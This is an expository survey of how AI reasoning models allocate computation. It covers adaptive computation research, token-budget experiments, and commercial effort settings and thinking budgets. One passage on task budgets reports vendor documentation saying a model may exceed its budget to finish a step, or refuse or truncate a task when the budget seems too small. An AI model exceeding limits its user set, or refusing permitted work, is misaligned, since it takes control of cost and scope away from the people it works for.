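In the 2010s, neural networks took over many tasks, such as recognizing images and speech. Most of them did the same amount of computation for every input of a given size. Classifying a photograph of a blank wall took as many operations as classifying one of a crowded street, so a controller had nothing to adjust. This can't explain the earlier decades, but it helps explain why the subject stayed marginal as AI products spread.

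In 2016, Alex Graves proposed *adaptive computation time* for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. It lets the network take a different number of steps on each item. After each step the network produces a number between 0 and 1, and it moves on to the next item once these numbers add up to a threshold just below 1. If they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after three steps and averages the three results with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The last weight is reduced so that the weights add up to 1. Training penalizes both errors and extra steps, so the network learns to take more steps where they help, but it doesn't explicitly estimate what another step is worth.

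The method greatly improved performance on artificial tasks such as sorting numbers, but helped little with predicting text from Wikipedia. Graves also found it quite sensitive to the size of the penalty, which the designer had to choose. In 2018, Daniel Fojo, Víctor Campos and Xavier Giró-i-Nieto found that a network that repeated every item a fixed number of times did just as well on the tasks they tested.

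*Early-exit networks* add small classifiers partway through a larger network. If one classifier's confidence passes a threshold, the network returns its answer and skips the remaining layers. BranchyNet, an early example from 2016, made several image classifiers about 1.5 to 5 times as fast with little or no loss of accuracy. The designer sets the threshold in advance, so the amount of computation again depends on the input, but without runtime metareasoning.

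Such savings are hard to achieve on the hardware that companies use. Graphics processors are efficient because they handle many inputs together, and a batch isn't finished until its slowest input is. If nine inputs in ten could exit early, the chance that all the inputs in a batch of 32 could is only about 3%. Software can replace finished inputs with new ones, but this makes the system more complicated. A smaller network saves computation on every input and needs no such changes.

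### What changed when models began to reason in text

Judging by these systems, simple rules captured much of the available gain. This is good evidence for the weak claim that computation should depend on the input, but it supports the strong claim much less, because only SuperFetch clearly estimated expected benefit while it ran. Even a network that varies its own computation, like those described in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, may need only a fixed confidence threshold.

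Reasoning models removed several of the obstacles. A language model still does roughly the same work for each token, but it can reason for a hundred tokens or for tens of thousands, so the amount of computation can vary enormously without any change to the network. The software that runs these models already had to handle answers of different lengths, so it could replace finished answers in a batch with new requests. Long reasoning also made computation expensive and slow again.

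Deciding when to stop also came to take little computation, because the network that writes the reasoning produces the marker that ends it, with no separate calculation. Training can influence when that marker appears. By 2024, *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* had incorporated the value of computation into training.

Continual computation has become harder to justify in one respect, because work begun early for one user on a shared server can delay another, as Zhang notes. Guessing what a user will ask is also risky. In Zhang's earlier example of text that arrives piece by piece, a system that guesses the question correctly 60% of the time answers on time in only 60% of cases, so guessing is better than indexing every piece only when there is too little processor time for the index.

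Hand-written rules are still in use. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (October 2026) draws on the comparison of benefit and cost from rational metareasoning to explain its design, but it separately specifies the rules its system follows.

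## Do language models spend computation where it is worth most?

A reasoning model makes its metalevel decisions, which are what to compute and when to stop, one token at a time. At each step, the network gives a probability to every token that could come next, including the marker that ends the reasoning. If that marker has a probability of 0.1% at every step, the reasoning runs for another 1,000 tokens on average, compared with about 50 if the probability is 2%. Ordinary tokens affect what the model computes next, since the words "let me check that" begin a different computation from the word "alternatively".

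Training can shape the probabilities so that the model behaves as if it calculated the value of a computation, even though no part of this process has to do so. In the same way, the planner with a stored rule for the airport trip ran the right number of simulations just by counting. Experiments can check whether a model behaves this way. If it does, it should reason longer when more reasoning is more likely to correct its answer, and when a right answer is worth more. It should also stop sooner when the tokens would be more useful on another question.

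### Reasoning less on easy questions

In early research, a rule outside the model decided how to spend computation on each question. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared two uses of extra computation: searching among candidate solutions using a model that scores each step, and adapting the model's own responses to the question. The better approach depended heavily on the question's difficulty. Choosing the approach for each question was more than four times as efficient as best-of-N, which generates a fixed number of answers and keeps the one that scores highest. On questions that a small model could sometimes solve unaided, extra computation let it outperform a model 14 times as large when both used the same total computation. This is strong evidence for the weak claim that computation should depend on the input, but the language model didn't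 choose the allocation itself.

De Sabbata and colleagues, also in 2024, trained the model to make the choice. Their reward, a version of the value of computation, is how much a chain of reasoning raises the probability of the right answer, minus a penalty that grows with the chain's length. A long chain therefore scores badly on a question that the model would have answered correctly without it. They used expert iteration, in which the model writes several chains for each question, the researchers train it on those with the highest rewards, and the improved model repeats the process.

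Across three models, this reduced the number of tokens by 20% to 37% compared with ordinary prompting and STaR, with about the same accuracy. STaR is an earlier method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning without penalizing length. The table shows the average number of tokens the models wrote on hard and easy questions.

| Model | Method | Hard questions | Easy questions | Saving on easy questions |
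|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Prompt only | 222 | 221 | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 195 | 128 | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Value-of-computation reward | 145 | 72 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 202 | 130 | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Value-of-computation reward | 139 | 89 | 36% |

With only a prompt to reason step by step, the small model wrote as much on easy questions as on hard ones. The new reward made it much better at matching length to difficulty. The larger model also used fewer tokens, but the ratio of tokens used on easy questions to tokens used on hard ones stayed the same as under STaR, so it had learned to write less without learning where reasoning helps.

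On MMLU-CF, a test unlike the training questions, the small model used 36% fewer tokens than it did with STaR and scored slightly higher (29.5% against 27.0%). The larger model used 28% fewer tokens but scored lower (36.4% against 40.2%).

Calculating this reward requires the right answer, so a model can't do it when a user asks a new question. It can only apply the habits it learned from the reward during training.

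Other researchers tried simpler rewards in 2025, and some added a length penalty to the reward for a right answer. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe AdaptThink in *ROI-Reasoning* as a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to skip reasoning. These methods treat each question separately, so they penalize a wasted token by the same amount whatever else the model could have used it for.

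### Putting a price on tokens

When questions share a budget, the real cost of a token is what it could have achieved on another question. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn this cost into a price. In their experiments, a model answers each question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, and the majority answer counts. For each question the system should choose the number of samples *b* that maximizes

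accuracy with *b* samples − λ*b*,

where λ is the price of a sample. A higher price never leads to more sampling in total, so the designer can adjust λ until the average matches the available budget.

Suppose we subtract 0.02 from a question's expected accuracy for each sample the model takes. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time, however many samples it takes, should get one sample, and so should a question it never gets right. If eight samples would raise accuracy from 55% to 75%, the question should get all eight, because their net value is 0.75 − 0.16 = 0.59, compared with 0.55 − 0.02 = 0.53 for one sample. The best allocation in the experiments also gave most of the computation to questions of medium difficulty.

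This calculation requires knowing the accuracy at every budget, which takes many runs. Zhai and colleagues therefore did the calculation in advance and trained a small classifier to predict the best number of samples from easily computed features, such as the question's length and the model's uncertainty in one quick call. With a budget of three samples per question on competition mathematics, the classifier raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy to 57.5%, compared with 53.4% for random budgets. Perfect allocation would have reached 58.6%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B also gained about four points over random budgets.

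Zhai and colleagues report larger gains, of five to six points, over a fixed budget. But that budget was only two samples, and a majority vote between two answers can't improve on one, because the answers either agree or tie. The classifier, rather than the language model, is the metalevel controller in this system, since it sets how many answers the model generates.

Zhao and colleagues trained a language model to allocate its own tokens. It had to answer three mathematics problems in a fixed order, with a shared limit of 1,024 or 512 tokens. Before each problem, it either predicted whether it would need fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more, or said it would skip the problem. The researchers first trained it on examples, labelling problems that it repeatedly failed as ones to skip. They then used reinforcement learning with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The model earned a point for a right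 answer only if the solution's length fell in the predicted range, so a correct solution that was shorter than predicted earned nothing.

The table shows average scores out of three for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, when the harder problems tended to come first.

| Training | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Examples of right answers | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning for right answers | 1.19 | 0.68 |
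| Examples that include cost predictions | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Full method, with cost predictions in both stages | 1.12 | 0.93 |

Much of the improvement came from training on right answers, without predicting computation use. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly better than the full method. But it did badly when the limit was halved, which suggests that the model had learned a pace suited to 1,024 tokens. The version that predicted its computation use adjusted better to a limit that wasn't used in training.

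A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.87 and 0.49 on the same papers without this training. The comparison shows that even a very small model can learn to ration tokens, but not that the small model is better at mathematics, because limits this tight penalize any model that writes long solutions.

### Exams with one budget

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning models ration tokens without special training. Seven models took exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each exam had one token budget, and each question was marked with its point value. The models could answer in any order, skip questions or come back to them. Five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen families. The other two, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, were much more recent.

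The researchers split each model's reasoning by question and counted the tokens in each part. They calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. They treated a question as seriously attempted if the model wrote at least 200 tokens about it or returned to it at least once.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of effort with position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
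| Correlation of effort with difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of effort with points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Questions seriously attempted (open models) | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Score compared with an equal split of the budget | +2.6 points | −0.4 points | −5.0 points |

On average, the models spent less effort on later questions (a correlation of −0.34 between effort and position), and the number of points a question was worth barely affected how much effort they spent on it. All the models tended to work through the questions in the order they appeared. In the longest exams, the two DeepSeek-V4 models seriously attempted only 23% and 29% of the questions.

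The clearest sign that these models weren't following the value of computation is that they didn't respond to points. When points are assigned at random, as they were for this measurement, a 15-point question deserves more effort than a 1-point question of the same difficulty. The points are printed next to each question, so reading them takes almost no computation. Difficulty, by contrast, is hard to judge in advance, so a model might reasonably start at the top and find out how hard each question is by working on it.

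The models spent more tokens on harder questions, but this tendency weakened as the exams grew longer. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models react to difficulty instead of planning for it. A model that has started a hard question keeps working on it, and in a short exam it has enough tokens to do so.

To test whether the models chose good questions, the researchers had each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They then ranked the questions by points per token, counting any that the model still got wrong as zero. In exams of ten questions with random points, arranged from easy to hard, the questions a model attempted overlapped 59% with the highest-ranked ones, exactly as expected by chance, and 76% with the earliest ones. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the model had failed even with the large budget. Some of that waste was unavoidable,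 since failure can't always be predicted.

The order of the questions greatly affected the scores of the strongest models. When easy questions were worth the most and came first, answering in the order listed was close to ideal. When the same questions were listed hardest first, the DeepSeek-V4 models still mostly answered in the order listed, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 points. Most of the open models scored about the same in both arrangements.

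Telling the models to plan how to use their computation helped them attempt more questions. In 20-question exams, the open models seriously attempted 54% of the questions, up from 40%. But the correlation between their effort and the points each question was worth fell from 0.16 to 0.08. In a similar test with short programs, the models worked almost exactly in order, and points again made hardly any difference.

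On exams of 20 questions, all seven models did worse when they allocated the tokens themselves than when each question had its own prompt and an equal share. An equal split is about the simplest rule a designer could write. But separate prompts also prevent one question from interfering with another, so not all of the difference comes from allocation.

The exam's design may have encouraged some of this behaviour. The standard instructions ended by telling the models to think through each question carefully, which suggests working through all of them in turn. They also stated the total token budget but gave no running count of tokens used, so a model had to estimate how much was left.

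### Plans made in advance

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested planning separately from solving. A model first attempted every problem in a set, and the researchers recorded which ones it got right and how many tokens it used. The model then saw the set again, with a budget of fewer tokens than it had used the first time. Before solving anything, it had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to use on each. The problems covered competition mathematics, science, programming and expert knowledge. The researchers tested 20 open and commercial models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning.

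The researchers scored each plan against the recorded runs in two ways. The lenient version treated the plan's token amounts as advice, so each problem used as many tokens as it had in the record. The strict version treated the amounts as binding. Suppose a recorded solution took 3,100 tokens. Under the strict version, a plan that allows 3,000 gets no points and still uses up all 3,000, while a plan that allows 6,000 gets the points but uses nearly twice as much of the budget as necessary.

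The models' plans fell well short of the best possible ones, by amounts that varied between subjects. Extended reasoning improved planning for some models but not others. Scores dropped substantially under the strict rule. The errors persisted in sets of only problems the model had solved before, so the models were bad at predicting how much computation they would need even when they didn't have to predict whether they would succeed.

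The best possible plan relies on knowing exactly how each run turned out, which no planner could know in advance. The strict rule also treats the length of one recorded run as the number of tokens the problem requires, although a second attempt might have taken fewer. The budget doesn't include the tokens a model uses to write its plan, so the test can't show whether planning would have helped enough to justify those tokens.

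### When more reasoning does harm

Reasoning models can write far too much on trivial questions, a problem known as *overthinking*. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta cite evidence for this and for the opposite fault, abandoning promising approaches to hard questions too soon. Long reasoning on an easy question wastes tokens, but it isn't always clear whether it also makes answers worse.

In *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared stopping with continuing from the same point in a model's reasoning on school and competition mathematics. They paused the model every 256 tokens and made it answer. From each pause, they also ran four separate continuations of 256 tokens, each followed by an answer. This comes close to measuring the value of a computation directly, for questions whose answers the researchers know.

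| Model | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 10.2% | 0.9% |

Further reasoning was much more likely to fix a wrong answer than to damage a right one. But most answers were already right, so the small risk of damage applied more often. At these average rates, continuing raises Qwen3-8B's expected accuracy only if its current answer has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the threshold is 9%. Below these thresholds, continuing lowers accuracy on average, even if tokens are free.

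Unlike the careful reasoner in the theory, a language model has no dependable way to ignore what it has just written.

Additional reasoning also had diminishing returns. When Chu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B continue for 128 tokens, it corrected 19% of its wrong answers. Quadrupling this to 512 tokens raised the share to only 36%.

They then tested simple controllers that decided which of many questions should get the next 256 tokens. One controller estimated only how likely the current answer was to be wrong. Others also estimated how likely further reasoning was to repair or damage that answer, which is closer to the value of computation. Further reasoning may be much more likely to repair a wrong answer caused by an arithmetic slip than one caused by a method that will never work.

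The score was accuracy averaged over a range of budgets. A controller that looked only for likely errors improved the score by 1.8% for Qwen3-8B and 1.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, compared with giving each question the next block in turn. The two controllers that estimated the effect of further reasoning improved on this very little. The only clear further gain was 0.7%, for one of them on the DeepSeek model, and both did slightly worse than the first controller on the Llama model.

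The best schedule, chosen with perfect knowledge of how every continuation would turn out, beat taking turns by 7% for Qwen3-8B and 12% for the DeepSeek model, which was more than the controllers gained. The controllers fell short partly because they valued only the next block. Even a schedule based on the true value of each next block did clearly worse than one that also took later blocks into account.

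Better signals can also use more computation than they save. A model's answer is more likely to be right if several independent attempts agree on it, but running those attempts takes computation. When Chu and colleagues counted the extra attempts as part of a controller's computation, its score on the DeepSeek model fell from 0.819 to 0.672, below the 0.813 for simply taking turns.

### Adding an explicit controller

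The controllers in that audit were small statistical models. A language model could be the controller instead, with its own instructions and share of the budget. *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Scoville, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first rates a task on 16 kinds of mental demand, such as logical reasoning and abstraction. After each round of work, the system estimates which demands remain and decides how much effort the next round needs.

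It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average accuracy on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming from 66.7% to 84.2%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by about 23 points each. But the baseline figures look unusually low. GPT-5.4 solved only 5% of the competition mathematics problems when called directly, which is hard to believe of a model reasoning normally.

A more useful comparison kept the rounds of checking and revising but removed the ratings of demand and set effort to the maximum throughout. Accuracy fell by only 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 points for the three models, so nearly all of the improvement came from working in rounds rather than from estimating what the task still needed.

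*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, September 2026) gives the best evidence so far for explicit metareasoning with strong models. In its system, workers attempt the task and a controller decides what they work on. The controller updates a short summary of progress, proposes several next steps, judges which are worth the computation given the remaining budget, and sends the chosen work to the workers with whatever earlier results they need. The language model judges worth verbally and does not calculate expected value.

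The comparison system used the same models and workers, but chose each step in a single call after reading the whole history. Both systems had a budget of 100 model calls per problem on the first three benchmarks below and 1,200 on the fourth, including the controller's own calls. On the first three, the workers only return text, so the system is in effect a self-directing tool. On the fourth, ProgramBench, which requires rebuilding a program from its documentation and behaviour, the workers are agents that edit files and run commands. Each cell gives the score without the explicit controller, then with it.

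| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| Long chains of reasoning (LongCoT-mini) | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| Rebuilding programs (ProgramBench) | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The explicit controller did better in all 12 comparisons, by about four points on average. On ProgramBench it also beat two commercial coding agents that used the same models, Codex (58.0%) and Claude Code (65.5%).

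Some of the gain came from recognizing good work. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote proofs, the workers' own confidence was higher for a correct proof than for an incorrect one about 55% of the time, little better than chance. The controller's verdicts ranked the correct proof higher about 88% of the time.

But the two systems used different amounts of the same budget. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, the comparison system stopped after using about 18% of its allowed calls, while the explicit controller used nearly all of them. The controller scored 7.8 points higher but made about five times as many calls. Whether the gain was worth the extra calls depends on the price of a call, which the experiment doesn't specify. More calls alone don't explain the whole gain, since the comparison system with Claude Opus 4.8 doubled its calls as its budget grew and gained less than three points.

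With smaller budgets, the controller's overhead could outweigh its benefit. At 400 calls on ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the explicit controller and 62.7% without it. The planner in the earlier example faced the same trade-off when choosing a search method.

The controller also did worse than the simpler system on chess problems. Based on a sample of runs, Dahal and colleagues suspect that extra checking led it to abandon correct answers. They changed several things at once, including how the controller stored its history, so we can't credit all the gains to judging the value of each step.

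### Habits that resemble good allocation

Learned habits explain the evidence better than the idea that models make a general estimate of the value of computation. A model that reasons until its answer seems settled will write more on hard questions than on easy ones. This habit comes fairly close to spending computation where it is worth most when there is one question, tokens are plentiful and all right answers count equally, as in much of the training that reasoning models receive. It works poorly when questions compete for tokens or differ in importance. The model that Zhao and colleagues trained with ordinary reinforcement learning similarly did well at the token limit used in training but poorly at half that limit.

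How well the habits work also depends on the task. Points had almost no effect on mathematics or programming exams. The benefit of an explicit controller ranged from under half a point to more than nine, depending on the model and benchmark.

None of these experiments included the strongest models available in December 2026. The repair and damage rates come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters working on fairly easy mathematics, so they probably don't apply to stronger models, although even a very strong model could change a right answer to a wrong one. The neglect of points is more likely to persist, because the DeepSeek-V4 models were stronger than the open ones but no more responsive to points. Newer models have had more practice with long tasks, which may have taught them to budget better, but finding out would require another exam. The gains with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 suggest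 that frontier models were still leaving some useful computation undone in September 2026.

For now, a designer who needs 20 questions answered within one budget has little reason to let the model divide it. Sending each question separately with its own token limit worked better for all seven models in the exams, and a few lines of code could raise the limit for questions that are worth more.

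## Who sets how long a commercial reasoning model thinks?

The companies that sell reasoning models let customers influence how much a model reasons, but seldom let them set the exact amount. The usual control is *reasoning effort*, a setting such as "low" or "high" that roughly controls how much the model reasons. The older alternative is a *thinking budget*, a limit on the number of tokens a model can use for reasoning before it answers.

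### Effort levels in late 2026

OpenAI's developer guide lists seven levels, from none to max, for a setting that "guides the model on how much to think", although each model accepts only some of these levels. At every level, the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. Customers can separately turn on a "pro" mode, in which the model does more work before giving a single answer.

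Anthropic offers five effort levels, from low to max. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The company's software writes the chosen level into the prompt as text. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, a model set to medium may skip reasoning on simple questions, while one set to high almost always reasons.

The effort level on Claude models affects their reasoning and also how many files they read, how often they use other software and how many steps they take before reporting back, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. At the highest levels, Anthropic saw Claude Fable 5.2 start subagents, which are further copies of a model, to check its own work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that subagents can account for a large part of a session's cost.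 A customer who raises the effort level therefore pays for more computation and for different kinds of it, and the model chooses the mix.

The September 2026 version of Google's *Gemini thinking* describes up to four thinking levels, from minimal to high. Gemini 4 came out later, so its settings may differ. By default, the models adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request. According to the documentation of AG2, a toolkit for building agents, a high level permits long reasoning but doesn't force it.

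| Control | What the customer sets | What the model decides | Default | Hard limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning effort | A level | Length and content of the reasoning | Medium on most models | No |
| Anthropic's effort | A level | Reasoning, use of other software, number of steps | High on Claude Fable 5.2, medium on Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Google's thinking level | A level | Length and content of the reasoning | Medium on Gemini 3.8 Flash, high on Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
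| Anthropic's task budget | Tokens for a whole task | How to divide them | None | No |
| Maximum output tokens (all three) | Tokens per response | Everything up to the cutoff | Varies | Yes |

Developers who use these models in their own programs pay for every reasoning token, including those the company doesn't show them. OpenAI's models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's price as $50 per million output tokens, so 300 reasoning tokens cost 1.5 cents and 30,000 cost $1.50. Subscribers to Anthropic's app don't pay by the token, but higher effort uses up their allowance sooner.

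### Limits in tokens

All three companies also let developers set a binding limit on the total number of tokens in a response. Google describes this limit as a cutoff that does not change how the model allocates its reasoning, so the model may still be reasoning when the software stops it. The developer then pays for the reasoning but may get no answer, just as a contract algorithm may give none if it is stopped early. OpenAI suggests that developers initially reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer. With GPT-6 Astra, 25,000 tokens would cost up to $1.25.

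The Qwen team at Alibaba avoided this problem in Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a limit that applies only to the reasoning. When the model reaches it, software stops the reasoning and inserts an instruction to answer with what it has. The model can do this without specific training, and its accuracy in mathematics, science and programming rose steadily with the limit in the team's tests, so it behaves much like an anytime algorithm.

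Users can also switch off Qwen3's reasoning with a short command in the prompt. Some newer open models have adopted the commercial style of control, according to *Reasoning effort* in the documentation of Doubleword, a company that runs open models for others. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, accepts all seven levels that OpenAI uses.

Anthropic's task budget, a feature still in testing in mid-2026, is closer to a proper contract. The developer states how many tokens the model has for a whole task, and the model receives a running countdown. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of a model that checks a company's code for security problems with a budget of 100,000 tokens. It uses 5,000 on reasoning and a first command, the results of that command take up 2,800, and further reasoning and a second command take 4,000. After more steps, the model finishes having used 19,000 of its 100,000 tokens.

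The models in Fan and colleagues' exams were given their total budget but no running count of what they had used. A countdown therefore removes one possible cause of their poor rationing, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within its budget. Anthropic notes that Claude may exceed the budget to finish a step when stopping halfway would cause more trouble. If the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, the model may refuse the task, attempt only part of it or stop early. Anthropic therefore advises developers to run typical tasks without a budget first, then start with a budget that would have been enough for 99% of them.

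### From budgets to levels

Numerical budgets were the normal control for Google's and Anthropic's models in 2025. Apidog's *Set budget on thinking models* describes the number as "guidance" for an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google Cloud calls it a soft upper limit and says that if no budget was set, the model chose its own amount of reasoning, up to 8,192 tokens. With Gemini 3, Google replaced the number with levels, which Google Cloud says are simpler to configure. A request that includes both now returns an error.

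Anthropic phased out numerical reasoning budgets over several models. Its earlier reasoning models required developers to set a maximum number of reasoning tokens whenever they turned reasoning on, according to AWS's *Extended thinking* (2026). Effort levels arrived in a test version with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, according to a developer's blog, maju-tech's *LLM Reasoning Modes (3/6)* (2026). Opus 4.6 introduced *adaptive thinking*, in which the model decides on each request whether to reason and for how long. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* lists numerical budgets as deprecated for that model. Opus 4.7, released on April 16, 2026, rejects them, according to baeseokjae's *Claude Opus 4.7 budget_tokens breaking change 2026* (2026). Anthropic's *Migration guide* says the old budget "has no direct replacement".

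Anthropic says adaptive thinking suits a mixture of trivial and complex requests, and long tasks where the right amount of reasoning varies from step to step. This is the second premise of the argument for self-direction, and a good reason to let the model vary its reasoning. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the budget, since a model can vary its reasoning within a limit that the customer sets, as Gemini 2.5 did. A company may find levels such as "high" easier to maintain, because it can change what they mean for each new model, while a number of tokens stays fixed.

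OpenAI used levels throughout this period but kept changing which ones it offered. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* records that OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium and couldn't skip reasoning, while GPT-5.1 skipped it by default. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* listed xhigh as the highest level for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 added max and the pro mode. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* notes that GPT-6 Astra no longer accepts the level "none".

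By late 2026, customers could not switch off reasoning on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Prompt instructions to skip reasoning have also become less effective. Claude Fable 5.1 usually answered without reasoning when the prompt included a line such as "answer directly without deliberating". In Anthropic's tests, such a line didn't stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above, and the company advises developers to delete it and lower the effort level.

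A developer who doesn't choose an effort level gets the company's default. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a developer who changes only the model's name gets one level less effort. A set of personal notes, knowledge-space's *Claude Adaptive Thinking & Effort Control*, attributes worse results in thousands of sessions to a lower default in March 2026. The notes are weak evidence for the size of the effect, but a change of default could easily go unnoticed until the work got worse.

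### The router in ChatGPT

OpenAI tried to remove the choice when it released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. A program called a *router* read each question and sent it to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Zeff (2025) reported in *ChatGPT's model picker is back, and it's complicated* that OpenAI hoped this would replace the long menu of models, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he hates. The arrangement resembles the two-system mind that Milli and colleagues studied.

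Early on, the router stopped working for much of one day, and GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, Altman wrote in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2025)). Altman promised to change how the router made decisions, to show which model was answering and to make it easier for users to ask for reasoning themselves. Within a week, ChatGPT offered a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". Auto kept the router, and Zeff quotes Altman's prediction that most users would want Auto. OpenAI also let users send 3,000 messages a week to the reasoning model.

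Users objected to several changes at once in this episode, though it is often told as a rejection of automatic routing. OpenAI had removed its older models from users' accounts without notice, and many people wanted GPT-4o back for its own sake. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints about broken workflows, being forced to use GPT-5, and the "invisible model picker". The company restored GPT-4o, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that paying users also regained access to o3 and other older models. The episode therefore doesn't show how users would have received a router that worked from the first day and left the old models in place. Even then, Goldman (2025) suggested in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that routing might be the future of AI.

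The complaint about invisibility still has some merit on its own. When a route planner stops searching too early, the driver can see the route and compare it with one they know. A ChatGPT user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the question was too hard or the router had sent it to the wrong model, so they didn't know whether asking again with more reasoning would help.

### What a higher setting buys

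The companies publish fewer measurements than a customer would need, but Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 includes some useful ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the best score of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 76% fewer output tokens. At its highest effort, it scored 4.3 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.5 with 48% fewer tokens. Opus 4.5 therefore used about 2.2 times as many tokens at the highest effort as at medium, and scored roughly four points higher.

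Returns seem to diminish at higher effort settings. Anthropic tells developers that Fable 5.2 has most of its capability at high, and that max often costs more than xhigh for only a small gain. It also warns that max can lead Opus 4.7 to overthink some simpler tasks. OpenAI similarly recommends xhigh only where a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. Both companies sell tokens, so their advice to use fewer is fairly credible.

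Whether a small gain in accuracy is worth its price depends on the value of a right answer. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time at high effort, using 10,000 reasoning tokens, and 82% of the time at xhigh, using 30,000. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, the extra 20,000 tokens cost 80 cents. They raise the chance of a right answer by two percentage points, so they are worth buying only if a right answer is worth more than $40. It might well be worth that much to a lawyer checking a contract, but not to a student checking homework.

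The same effort level can mean different amounts of reasoning on different models. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. Labels can also be hard to match across one company's products. In a forum post titled *Which API thinking_effort levels map to GPT-5.2 Pro "Standard" vs "Extended"*, a ChatGPT user asked which of OpenAI's developer settings corresponded to the two "thinking times" on the website.

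Both companies therefore advise developers to try several levels on their own tasks, which measures a few points on a performance profile. For a single failure, Anthropic suggests raising the effort if the model skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and choosing a more capable model if it had everything it needed, clearly tried and was still wrong. A developer who follows this rule of thumb is in effect judging whether more computation would have had any value.

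### Effort as a price

An effort level roughly sets a penalty on computation, like λ in Zhai and colleagues' formula. A customer who selects "high" in effect lowers λ, and the model still has to decide how much computation each question deserves. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* explains in similar terms that Claude sizes its work to the problem and that effort shifts that baseline up or down.

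The analogy is loose, because a level has no units. It also combines money and delay, which customers may value differently. Anthropic sells speed separately through a "fast mode", which doubles Fable 5.2's price to $80 per million output tokens. A 10,000-token response then costs 80 cents instead of 40, so if fast mode delivers it a minute sooner, the customer has paid 40 cents for that minute. None of the controls described here lets customers state what a right answer is worth. Doing so might not help much, since the points printed next to each question in Fan and colleagues' exams had almost no effect on the models.

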